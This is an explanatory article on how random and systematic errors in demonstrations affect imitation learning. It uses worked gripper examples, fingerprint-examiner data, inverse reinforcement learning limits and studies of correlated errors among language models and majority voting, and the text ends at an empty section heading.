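# Random and systematic demonstrator error in imitation learning

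## Imitation learning and the kinds of demonstrator error

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of someone else performing it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) allows for one or more experts, who may be people or programs. The method suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily reduce to rules or a score, such as picking up a cup or holding a conversation. In an early example, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, used a program to turn a flight simulator's log into a decision tree, which then served as the simulated plane's autopilot.

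Recorded demonstrations contain mistakes because demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily, as Santana (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. Whether a learner copies these mistakes or outperforms its demonstrators depends largely on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

### From demonstrations to a policy

A demonstrator is the person or program that supplies the recordings, and the learner is the system in training. In an example from Santana, a person steers an agent around obstacles with a keyboard. At each time step, the log stores the situation (the agent's position and the obstacles near it) and the action the person chose. From these pairs, the learner must derive a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

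Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from demonstrations. It treats the task as an ordinary prediction problem, like labelling photographs, with the situation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the right answer. A neural network predicts the action, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the recorded action, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, one small batch of examples at a time. For a numerical action such as a steering angle, the usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. For a choice among separate options, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's choice. This loss is zero when that probability is one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

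The loss in behavioural cloning depends only on how well the network predicts the demonstrator's actions, not on whether the agent reached its target or hit a wall. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines cloning as learning a mapping from situations to actions without explicitly modelling a reward. Cloning instead assumes that the expert acts optimally, an assumption Santana states outright. So when the demonstrator makes a mistake, the mistake counts as the correct action for that situation, and a network that predicts the better action has a higher loss.

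A clone does not necessarily copy every fault of its demonstrator, although Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that an imitation learner is not, in general, meant to outperform its expert. A network can copy only what it can predict. If a demonstrator's hand twitches left as often as right, and nothing in the situation indicates which way it will twitch, the prediction with the lowest squared loss is the movement without the twitch. Researchers who clone human pilots call this the clean-up effect.

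Clones also fail when the demonstrations are good. The learner's own small errors carry it into situations the demonstrators never visited, where its predictions get worse and carry it further off course. This is called covariate shift. A standard remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reached, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. This improves coverage but doesn't help if the expert's answers are wrong in the same way as the original demonstrations.

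### Four parts of a demonstrated action

For a numerical action *a*, what a demonstrator did is a sum:

*a* = best action + shared error + individual habit + random slip

The best action is the one that would best serve the task in a given situation. If every demonstrator acted in that situation many times, the shared error would be the gap between the average of all their actions and the best action. An individual habit would be the gap between one demonstrator's average and the group's average, and a random slip would be the gap between a single action and that demonstrator's average. Shared errors and habits are both systematic because they recur in the same direction in the same kind of situation. By construction, habits average to zero across the group and slips average to zero for each demonstrator, but averaging over the group does not remove the shared error.

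Laboratories have separated errors in this way for decades. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), an international standard for assessing test methods, defines the "bias of the measurement method" as the gap between the true value and the average result across all laboratories using the method. Its statistical model also includes a bias for each laboratory and an error term for each measurement. The 1994 edition illustrates the bias of a method with one for measuring sulphur that consistently fails to extract all of it. Every laboratory that correctly follows the method reports too little sulphur, and adding more laboratories does not reduce this bias.

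Psychologists make the same distinctions about human judgment. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, describe five friends at a shooting range who share one rifle. Their shots land close together but well off the bullseye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. The book that passage comes from also divides the scatter into categories, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates with examples. Some judges generally pass harsher sentences than others (level noise), underwriters differ over the price of a specific policy (pattern noise), and a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days (occasion noise). Level and pattern noise correspond to individual habits, and occasion noise corresponds to slips.

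Whether an error is shared depends on which group of demonstrators is considered. Suppose that one operator among 200 habitually grips too tightly. A clone trained only on her recordings will grip too tightly as well, because the tight grip is the average in that data set. When the data set pools all 200 operators, her habit is one among many, some tight and some loose, and it behaves almost like a slip. It still differs from a slip because it stays the same across her demonstrations, so a thousand recordings by five people contain a thousand slips but only five sets of habits. Similarly, if one instructor trained everybody in a factory, the instructor's quirk is a shared error within that factory but a local habit across a hundred factories.

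The 1994 edition lists things that can vary between measurements, including the operator, the equipment and its calibration. These add to the scatter only if they vary within the data set. A badly calibrated instrument therefore produces a hidden offset if everyone used that instrument, but visible spread if everyone brought their own. ISO also warns that the laboratory component is "relative to the overall average result", so it doesn't measure distance from the truth, and a demonstrator with no individual habit can still be wrong.

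### A gripper, a slot and a crooked camera

Operators steer a robot's gripper towards a slot, watching through a camera. The camera is slightly askew, which gives all the operators a shared error of 2 cm to the right. Each operator also has a habit of aiming a little left or right of the others, and these habits have a standard deviation of 1 cm. Slips, which differ from attempt to attempt, have a standard deviation of 3 cm and are independent of the habits.

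We can measure the typical error of a single demonstration by squaring the total error, averaging it over operators and attempts, and taking the square root. Squaring the sum produces cross terms, such as twice the habit times the slip, but these average to zero because habits and slips are independent and each averages to zero. The mean squared error is therefore 2² + 1² + 3² = 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, and its square root is about 3.7 cm. This calculation follows the rule that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, which Kahneman cites in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. Here the bias is the camera's 2 cm, and habits and slips together make up the noise.

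Slips account for 9 of those 14 units, so anyone who watched a handful of recordings would conclude that the operators have unsteady hands and would probably never think of the camera. Measured against the recordings, a policy that aims at the slot has an average squared loss of 14, while one that aims 2 cm to the right has a loss of 10. Behavioural cloning selects the policy with the lower loss, so a learner with recordings from many operators ends up aiming about 2 cm to the right of the slot.

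An operator who habitually aims 2 cm to the left of the others is therefore, on average, exactly on the slot. If habits follow a normal curve, only about 2% of operators aim that far left, and these accurate operators look like the worst when compared with their colleagues.

### The mean and the commonest choice

The mean of a set of numbers has the smallest average squared distance from them, so a clone that minimises squared loss tends toward the average of what demonstrators did. That is sensible for the gripper, but an average has no meaning for discrete choices, since no action lies halfway between pressing one button and pressing another. For these, the learner assigns a probability to each option and either samples from those probabilities or always takes the most probable option. Santana describes the same distinction in DAgger, which uses the predicted mean for continuous actions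 and the most probable action for discrete ones.

A learner's error rate can depend heavily on whether it samples from the choices demonstrators make or always takes the most common one. Suppose demonstrators at a junction take the correct exit 70% of the time. A learner that samples from accurately learned probabilities also errs 30% of the time, while one that always takes the most common exit is never wrong. If a misleading sign instead sends 60% of the demonstrators down the same wrong exit, sampling reproduces their 60% error rate, and taking the most common exit raises it to 100%. The four-part sum does not apply literally to such cases because one exit cannot be subtracted from another, but its categories still apply. A shared error here is a wrong choice that most of the group is drawn to by the same feature of the situation.

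People may pick up a cup by the handle or by the rim, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that averaging the two can give a grasp that doesn't work. Each way of acting is a mode, a peak in the distribution of actions. Neither grasp is a mistake, but the four-part sum assumes a single best action, so it would wrongly count the difference between them as error. The effect on performance can be large. On an insertion task with a tolerance of 1 mm, Gao and colleagues report a success rate of 6.7% for a network trained on squared error and 83.3% for implicit behavioural cloning, which learns a score for every candidate action and searches for the best one. The two methods also differ in other ways, so averaging may not account for the whole gap.

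A learner that keeps a whole distribution of actions needs a measure of mismatch between its distribution and the demonstrators'. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be taken in two directions. Forward KL penalises the learner for giving too little probability to actions that demonstrators took, and minimising it is equivalent to minimising the logarithmic loss of behavioural cloning. Because the penalty for leaving out an action is so large, the learner tends to spread some probability over everything demonstrators do, including their slips. This tendency is called mode-covering. Reverse KL penalises the learner for producing actions that demonstrators seldom take. The learner can then grasp every cup by the handle and ignore the rim with little penalty, which is called mode-seeking behaviour. Both directions compare the learner with what demonstrators do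 rather than with the best action, so with the crooked camera both lead to a point 2 cm right of the slot.

### Where demonstrations come from

Robot demonstrations mostly come from human operators. Gao and colleagues describe operators who move a leader arm that the robot copies, use a virtual-reality headset, or carry a handheld gripper with a camera, which requires no robot in the room. Reliability varies widely with the source. In AutoRT, a system in which language models propose tasks for robots to attempt, 82% of attempts under human remote control succeeded, compared with 21% for scripted programs and under 5% for RT-2, a learned policy.

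Some of the largest robot data sets are generated from a small number of human demonstrations. MimicGen starts with roughly 200, adapts the recorded movements to new object positions, and keeps the successful attempts, producing more than 50,000 demonstrations. Keeping only successes removes gross failures, but a quirk that doesn't spoil the task can be copied from one original into hundreds of generated demonstrations. The number of recordings therefore greatly overstates the number of independent demonstrators. Other data sets use scripted demonstrations. According to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026), simulated benchmarks built on these often fail to reproduce what happens with real robots, probably because the scripts lack properties that human demonstrations have. A technique that handles artificial errors well in a simulator may therefore not handle human errors.

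Human text is a far bigger source of demonstrations. Pretraining a language model to predict the next word is behavioural cloning, in which the text so far is the situation, the next word is the action, and everyone who wrote any of the text is a demonstrator. Different writers mostly make different typing errors, but many share the same popular misconceptions.

The demonstrator is increasingly another machine. Control engineers train small networks to copy model predictive control, a method that recomputes an optimal plan at every step. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives speed as a core motive, since the network often runs much faster than the controller it replaces. A deterministic controller makes no random errors, so any errors it has are systematic. Developers also train language models on the output of other language models. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish imitation,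 where the student sees only the action the teacher took, from distillation, where it sees the teacher's full probabilities ("80% right, 20% left"). This makes a modest difference to demonstrator error, because full probabilities remove the randomness of sampling a single action but not the teacher's systematic errors.

Pooling several AI models may help less than pooling several people. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models from four families answer 60 survey questions as if they were residents of 12 countries, then compared the answers with those of real respondents. Zerhoudi split each model's error into a part common to all six and a part of its own, much as in the sum for demonstrated actions, and found that 58% of the error variance was common. The models were simulating opinions rather than demonstrating a task, and the percentage would surely differ in other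 settings, but the result is still a reason to doubt that six models amount to six independent teachers.

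## Testing whether demonstrators' errors are independent or shared

A developer can use three steps to find out what kinds of errors a group of demonstrators makes. First, one person repeats the same situation many times, and the scatter of the attempts shows that person's slips. Next, several people face that situation, and the differences between their averages show their individual habits. Finally, the developer compares the whole group's average with something other than a demonstration, such as a measured outcome, and the remaining gap is the shared error. The order matters because each calculation uses the result of the one before it.

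Suppose ten operators each steer the gripper with the crooked camera towards the same slot 20 times. Slips will give each operator's attempts a variance of about 9 cm² (a standard deviation of 3 cm). The ten operators' average positions will have a variance of about 1.45 cm². Slips account for 9/20 = 0.45 of that, because averaging 20 attempts doesn't cancel them completely, and habits account for the remaining 1. With only one attempt per operator, the developer would measure a total variance of about 10 cm² and couldn't tell how much came from slips and how much from habits.

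Neither figure reflects the camera's effect. To detect it, someone has to measure at the slot itself, where the gripper lands 2 cm to the right on average. With this many operators and attempts, chance alone would typically shift the average by about 0.4 cm (the square root of 1/10 + 9/200), so 2 cm is a clear result. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten operators. If one operator had made all 200 attempts, slips would typically shift her average by just 0.2 cm, but nobody could tell how much of the offset was her own habit.

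### What each comparison misses

Repeated demonstrations by one operator measure her random errors accurately only if the attempts are independent. She may remember her last attempt and copy its mistakes or overcorrect them, and practice changes her aim. A mistake that keeps recurring is systematic, but we can't tell from her recordings whether other operators make it too.

Comparing operators shows only where they differ, so the 2 cm error from their shared camera cancels out when the developer subtracts one operator's average from another's. If half of the operators switch to a straight camera, their averages will differ from the others' by 2 cm. The developer will then know that the camera matters, but not which camera is straight.

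Measuring an outcome reveals shared errors only in that outcome. A tape measure can reveal the 2 cm offset, but not that every operator squeezes the part hard enough to weaken it. Outcomes also reveal little about causes when nobody has repeated the task, because a single failed insertion could come from a slip, a habit or the camera.

### Fingerprint examiners

When demonstrators choose between separate options, there are no averages to subtract, so researchers compare how often the same person repeats an error with how often someone else makes it. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, measured both rates for examiners who judge whether a print left at a crime scene came from a known person's finger. The researchers knew the true source of each print. About seven months after a first test, 72 examiners each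 compared 25 pairs of prints they had already seen, without being told that the pairs were repeats.

The most common outright error was missing a match, which these examiners did in 8.8% of their comparisons of matching prints. If misses were random, unrelated to the examiner or the prints, an examiner who had missed a match would miss it again about 8.8% of the time. Examiners repeated 68 of 226 misses, or 30%. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would miss the same match 19% of the time. The rise from 8.8% to 19% suggests that some matches are harder for examiners in general. The further rise to 30% is due to the individual examiner, largely because some examiners miss matches far more often than others.

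These rates can be converted into an error correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If two demonstrators both err at rate *p*, and one errs at rate *q* in the situations where the other has erred, the correlation is (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). It is roughly 0.11 for two different examiners and 0.23 for the same examiner on two occasions. Even the lower correlation roughly doubles the share of matches that both an examiner and a second examiner checking the work would miss, from about 0.8% if their errors were independent to the study's estimate of 1.7%.

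False matches, where an examiner links prints from two different people, look more like isolated slips. Examiners made six of these errors, each on a different pair, and more than 20 other examiners saw each pair without making the same error. The researchers retested four of the errors and none recurred, but four is too few to conclude much. Even if each error had a 30% chance of recurring, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing no recurrences in four retests.

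Examiners' memory of their earlier verdicts seems to have had little effect on their consistency. On whether a print was good enough to identify someone, they agreed with their own earlier verdict 92% of the time after a few days and 90% after seven months. But there is no known right answer to whether a print contains enough detail to justify a conclusion, so Ulery and colleagues use agreement among examiners as a surrogate for truth. This method would not detect a tendency to give up too early if the whole profession shared it.

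### Why recordings alone cannot reveal a shared error

Developers often have many recordings but no outside measurement, and more recordings do not make up for that lack. Suppose the best action in situation *s* is π(*s*) and the shared error is *b*(*s*), with habits and slips added as before.

In a rival account, the best action is π(*s*) + *b*(*s*) and there is no shared error. Any set of recordings has the same probability under both accounts. Evidence shifts belief between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other, so no number of recordings can favor either account. Somebody who began with even odds that the camera was crooked ends with even odds. The same is true of any other way to split the group's average action into a best action and a shared error, such as a best action 5 cm to the left of the average and a shared error of 5 cm to the right.

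The usual check on a trained network, testing it on held-out recordings, also fails because those recordings were made with the same camera.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, make this substitution explicitly. They model a recorded action as the expert's policy plus noise that averages to zero. They note that this loses no generality because any non-zero average "can be included as a constant" in the expert's policy. This is harmless for their goal of matching the expert. But for anyone trying to outperform the expert, that constant is the shared error, and the learner would imitate it as part of the expert's policy.

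Shao and colleagues also note that noise can mislead a clone even when it averages to zero. For example, a gust of wind from the left that lasts several time steps pushes both a robot's arm and its recorded movements to the right. In the recordings, an arm that is too far right therefore tends to keep moving right, and the clone learns this as if the operator had intended it. Gusts from the left and right cancel over the whole data set, but not among the situations where the arm is already off course. So before treating errors as harmless, a developer should check that they are unrelated to the situation, and should count separate attempts rather than time steps as independent evidence. Shao and colleagues remove this bias with instrumental variables, which belong with the remedies for shared error.

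### Inferring what the demonstrators wanted

A learner might outperform its demonstrators by working out what they were trying to do. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by inferring a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) from behaviour. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour does not determine the reward function without further assumptions.

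They treat a person's policy π as the result of two unknowns, a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases, so that *p*(*R*) = π. They also assume that the observer knows π perfectly, so the result doesn't depend on having too little data. Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. The one-line proof uses the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The operators' behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting the part in the slot, wanting it 2 cm to the right, or wanting something unrelated to the slot.

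The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing (the reward is zero everywhere), and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The person wants exactly what they did. The reward is 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for all others, and the planner picks the highest reward.
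- The person wants the opposite of what they did, and the planner always picks the lowest reward.

Anyone who has the true explanation can run its planner on its reward function to get π, then turn π into any of these three with a few more lines of code. So each of the three is at most those few lines longer than the true explanation. But the true explanation probably needs a lot of extra detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

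The true explanation has a similar alternative. Reversing the sign of the reward function and pairing it with a planner that reverses the sign back leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer. Simplicity therefore doesn't even distinguish people who want the part in the slot from people who want it anywhere else but choose the worst actions for achieving that.

Parts of the argument are open to dispute. The results apply only to programming languages that can express these basic operations briefly, since program length depends on the language and someone could design one in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones, and support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are. The sign reversal does not depend on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that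 simplicity fails as a test.

People nevertheless infer each other's aims all the time, and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others plausibly want and what counts as a mistake, which they did not get from observation alone. A developer has to supply such assumptions too, and a poor choice gives a confident wrong answer. Behavioural cloning in effect assumes that demonstrators wanted exactly what they did. A common alternative assumes that people choose better actions more often and otherwise err at random. This assumption implies that the gripper's operators were aiming 2 cm to the right. Using the tape measure avoids this error only because somebody has already decided that the slot is the target.

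### Forty passers-by and an ice cream

In *Demonstration Sidetracks*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that errors in robot demonstrations are random noise. They analysed recordings of 40 passers-by at a stand in a university building. After up to three minutes of practice, each person gave only one demonstration, using an Xbox controller to make a robot arm pick up one of four jars and pour a topping onto an ice cream.

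Two robotics experts replayed the recordings in a simulator and labelled suboptimal behaviour, and a third expert checked the labels. These "sidetracks" fall into four types. Explorations are movements in several directions that are unrelated to the task, mostly near the start. Mistakes are movements that contribute nothing or do harm. Pauses, which a script detected, are gaps of at least a second without input. Alignments are back-and-forth movements that bring the gripper closer to its target.

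Of the 40 people, 33 completed the task. The average demonstration contained 14.48 sidetracks (standard deviation 10.54), and sidetracks took up about 48% of the recorded time steps. This is good evidence that errors make up more than a small part of otherwise optimal recordings, and keeping only the successful attempts would not remove them. Some sidetracks may not be errors for the person who makes them, since someone who judges distance by eye may have to nudge the gripper back and forth. A robot with an accurate position sensor doesn't need these movements and would do better without them.

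Frequent errors can still be random, so Fang and colleagues looked at when the sidetracks occurred. They report that 59% of mistakes, 52% of explorations and 38% of pauses happened within four seconds of a switch between sub-tasks, in demonstrations averaging 84 seconds. They take this as a sign that sidetracks cluster around these switches.

The figures need a comparison with chance, because the 59% reported for mistakes could reflect a strong pattern or none. The task has seven phases, from lowering the arm to pouring, and therefore six changes. If "within four seconds" means four seconds before or after a change, the six eight-second windows cover 48 of the 84 seconds, or 57%, and somewhat less if short phases make the windows overlap. Mistakes scattered at random would fall in the windows about 57% of the time, so 59% would be no evidence of clustering, and explorations and pauses would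 be rarer near changes than elsewhere. But a caption in the same paper describes a four-second window around each change. If that means two seconds on either side, the windows cover 24 seconds, or 29%, and mistakes would be twice as common near changes as chance predicts.

Fang and colleagues also report that 54.7% of all sidetracks fell in a range of 40% around the changes. If those ranges cover 40% of the time, that is only modestly more than if sidetracks were spread evenly over time. The finding that 73% of alignments began and ended within 10 cm of a jar or the cup is weaker than it looks, because the experts partly identified alignments by whether the gripper ended up closer to its target.

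The clearest shared pattern is that people moved the arm in only one way at a time, such as forwards or sideways, in 75% of the time steps in which it moved. Each button or stick controls one kind of movement, and using several at once is harder, so the controller probably causes this pattern, just as the crooked camera caused the offset. A clone that samples from their actions would also tend to move along one axis at a time, even when a diagonal would be quicker.

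Mistakes could cluster strongly around changes, such as the start of a new sub-task, without being shared in the sense that matters for a clone. If one person veers left at that point and the next veers right, the timing is predictable but the errors still cancel. Pauses don't cancel, because when the best action is to move, every pause is an error in the same direction. A clone that averages over the demonstrations will then be too slow.

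Because each person gave only one demonstration, the study also cannot separate habits from slips. Someone with 30 sidetracks may be habitually clumsy or may have had one bad run. Two demonstrations from each of twenty people would have produced the same number of recordings and allowed a first estimate of both.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

All three comparisons are easy to run when the demonstrators are language models. A developer can ask one model the same question repeatedly, ask several models the same question, and check the answers against a key. Several groups have made the last two comparisons on a large scale, mostly with models that answer questions or judge other models' answers rather than write text for a learner to imitate.

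*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% for models that pick at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, against 13% for random picking. Some wrong answers tempt almost everyone, so agreement above the random rate is easy to reach, but a temptation common to all demonstrators is what produces a shared error. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more on their mistakes. More accurate models also agreed more, even when company and architecture differed.

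Accuracy complicates such comparisons. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Across 130 models, CAPA rose with accuracy, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

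They also trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, which is closer to imitation. The students gained more on tasks where their initial mistakes differed more from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. A learner that already knows something about the task can therefore share errors with its demonstrators before training begins, and you would miss this by comparing only the demonstrators.

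Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Item difficulty explains little of this correlation, which fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty. The errors also leaned toward one type, as about half of the confusions on those 51 pairs came from labeling a pair a contradiction when people did not.

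Kohli's nine models carry about as much information as two independent ones, by a formula explained in the next section. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were also worth only about two independent ones on the same kind of measure. The number depends on the standard of comparison. When Li and colleagues compared the models' combined answers with the full spread of human answers instead of a single correct one, the models did as well as two to four randomly chosen people.

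In Kohli's study, the answer that most of 100 people chose counts as correct. A misconception that people and models share is therefore scored as correct, and a model that avoids it is marked wrong. This scoring is fine for testing whether models imitate people faithfully, but a developer who uses it to test whether models are right will miss the errors that came from human text.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested stronger models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one erred, another also erred in 64% of cases, 7.7 times the rate expected if errors were independent. The corresponding correlation was 0.21 among ten weaker judges (five small models with two prompts each) and 0.07 between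 a strong model and a weak one. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison with the fingerprint examiners' 0.11, but the three strong models' errors are clearly far from independent.

Hard questions might explain the result, since all models are more likely to fail them. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty as measured by the weaker models' results, the average correlation among six strong models barely changed (0.465 before, 0.467 after). When they used the strong models' own results to measure difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.28. The second adjustment probably removes too much, because a question on which the strong models share a misconception also counts as hard by that measure.

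Wrong answer keys are another possible explanation, and a more worrying one for accurate models. If the key is wrong, every good model is marked wrong on the same question. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23, but they did this for the ten weaker judges, which err on more than a third of the questions. For models that are right 92% of the time, a few bad labels could account for a large part of the apparent errors. At least five of the six strong models failed together on 14 of the 400 questions, few enough for a person to check by hand.

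Hossain and colleagues recommend about 100 trusted labels for measuring error correlation. That seems too few for accurate demonstrators, since a model that is right 92% of the time makes only eight errors in 100 questions. Even with 400 questions, the 95% interval around the estimate of 0.56 ran from 0.42 to 0.68. A developer with accurate demonstrators needs either several hundred labels or a set of situations where errors are more likely.

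Using another model's answers as the answer key would save that labour, but it would hide any errors that model shares with the demonstrators. When Kim and colleagues graded models this way, the method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

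## Averaging out independent errors, and where averaging stops

How much a learner gains from extra demonstrators depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. When errors are independent, the average of 100 demonstrators has a mean squared error one hundredth of a single demonstrator's. When the correlation is 0.2, the average has about a fifth of a single demonstrator's error, and adding a million more demonstrators would barely reduce it.

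### Averaging numerical actions

Suppose that each of *n* demonstrators has a mean squared error of *s*² and that any two of them have an error correlation of *r*. A learner that minimises squared loss outputs roughly their average action, so its error is the sum of their errors divided by *n*. Squaring the sum gives *n*² products. Of these, *n* are one demonstrator's error squared, which averages *s*². The other *n*(*n* − 1) are one demonstrator's error times another's, which averages *rs*². Adding them up and dividing by *n*² gives:

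mean squared error of the average = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

For 100 demonstrators with a correlation of 0.2, this is *s*²(0.2 + 0.8/100) = 0.208*s*². Five independent demonstrators would give 0.2*s*², which is slightly lower. With only ten correlated demonstrators the figure is already 0.28*s*², and adding more can never bring it below 0.2*s*².

In general, *n* demonstrators with an average correlation of *r* are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, which is always less than 1/*r* if *r* is positive and less than 1. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, reached the same conclusion about experts. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the formula for committees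 that vote. Kohli's nine language models have an average correlation of 0.39, so they are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6.

Averaging ten demonstrators whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 gives a mean squared error of 0.19*s*², which is lower than any number of demonstrators with a correlation of 0.2 can reach. A developer who can afford more recordings should therefore look for people with different training or equipment before adding more of the same kind. If half of the gripper's operators used a straight camera, the average offset in the pooled recordings would fall from 2 cm to 1 cm, even if nobody knew which camera was straight.

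### The gripper with 500 demonstrations

Suppose 25 operators, all using the crooked camera, each give 20 demonstrations. The camera contributes 2² = 4 to the learner's mean squared error, the same as for a single demonstration. Habits contribute 1/25 = 0.04, because the learner averages over 25 of them, and slips contribute 9/500 = 0.018. The total is 4.058, so the learner typically misses by about 2.0 cm, and the camera accounts for nearly 99% of the squared error.

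The same 500 recordings could come from fewer or more people:

| Recordings | Typical miss, crooked camera | Typical miss, straight camera |
|---|---|---|
| 500 by one operator | 2.24 cm | 1.01 cm |
| 20 each by 25 operators | 2.01 cm | 0.24 cm |
| 1 each by 500 operators | 2.00 cm | 0.14 cm |

Spreading the recordings over 25 people instead of one cuts the miss by three quarters with the straight camera but makes little difference with the crooked one.

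The learner is still more accurate than the operators who taught it. A typical demonstration misses by 3.7 cm, and even an operator whose leftward habit exactly cancels the camera's offset misses by 3 cm because of slips. A developer who compared the learner only with the operators would find that it beat every one of them and might conclude that their errors had averaged out, even though the learner still has the full camera offset that they all share.

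The correlation formula is correct here only if the developer measures errors from the slot. Two operators' single attempts then have a correlation of 4/14, or 0.29. Statistical software normally subtracts each operator's average error first, which would remove the camera's constant offset and leave a correlation of zero.

### Voting on discrete actions

A learner cannot average "left" and "right", but it can pick the one most demonstrators chose. Suppose that eleven drivers independently choose between two exits and that each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which by the binomial distribution happens about 92% of the time. With 101 drivers, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

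Voting makes things worse when each driver is more likely to be wrong than right. If a misleading sign sends 60% of drivers down the wrong exit, the majority of eleven drivers is wrong about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. A learner that always takes the most common exit in thousands of recordings is therefore almost certain to take the wrong one every time, while a learner that samples from the recorded exits takes it about 60% of the time, as the drivers did.

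*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives the two usual conditions for majority voting to work, citing the French mathematician Condorcet among others. Individual accuracy must be better than chance, and errors must not be highly correlated. But two groups of demonstrators can have the same accuracy and the same error correlation and still produce very different majorities. Suppose there are two options in each situation:

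- In the first group, demonstrators are right 90% of the time in half of the situations and 60% of the time in the other half.
- In the second group, they are right 82.5% of the time in four fifths of the situations and 45% of the time in the remaining fifth.

Both groups are right 75% of the time overall and have an error correlation of 0.12. A large vote in the first group is almost always right, because the right answer has a majority in every situation. In the second group, a large vote is right only 80% of the time.

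A general theorem in *Odds Law* shows that, as the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the share of situations in which an individual voter is right less than half the time. If correlation between voters never pushes their chance of being right below half, it only slows the majority's convergence on the right answer. Averaging numbers is different, because any positive correlation leaves an error that more demonstrators cannot remove.

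The second group's overall accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, but its accuracy in the difficult fifth of situations falls from 45% to zero. A developer therefore needs to check accuracy separately in different kinds of situations, especially those where mistakes have serious consequences.

Language models that vote on answers often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. If 15 voters made independent errors and each was right 70% of the time, their majority would be right about 95% of the time.

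In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models made calls on shares, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for three independent voters of the same accuracy. By the formula for correlated demonstrators, the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent models. The models in both studies were voters rather than demonstrators, but a learner trained on their pooled answers would face the same problem if it always chose the most common answer.

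Training several learners on the same recordings and taking a majority vote is a poor substitute for independent demonstrators. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that generate their own training data and keep the answers chosen by majority vote. On problems unlike those in training, voting worked less well when the models had trained on shared data than when each had its own.

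### Low-temperature sampling

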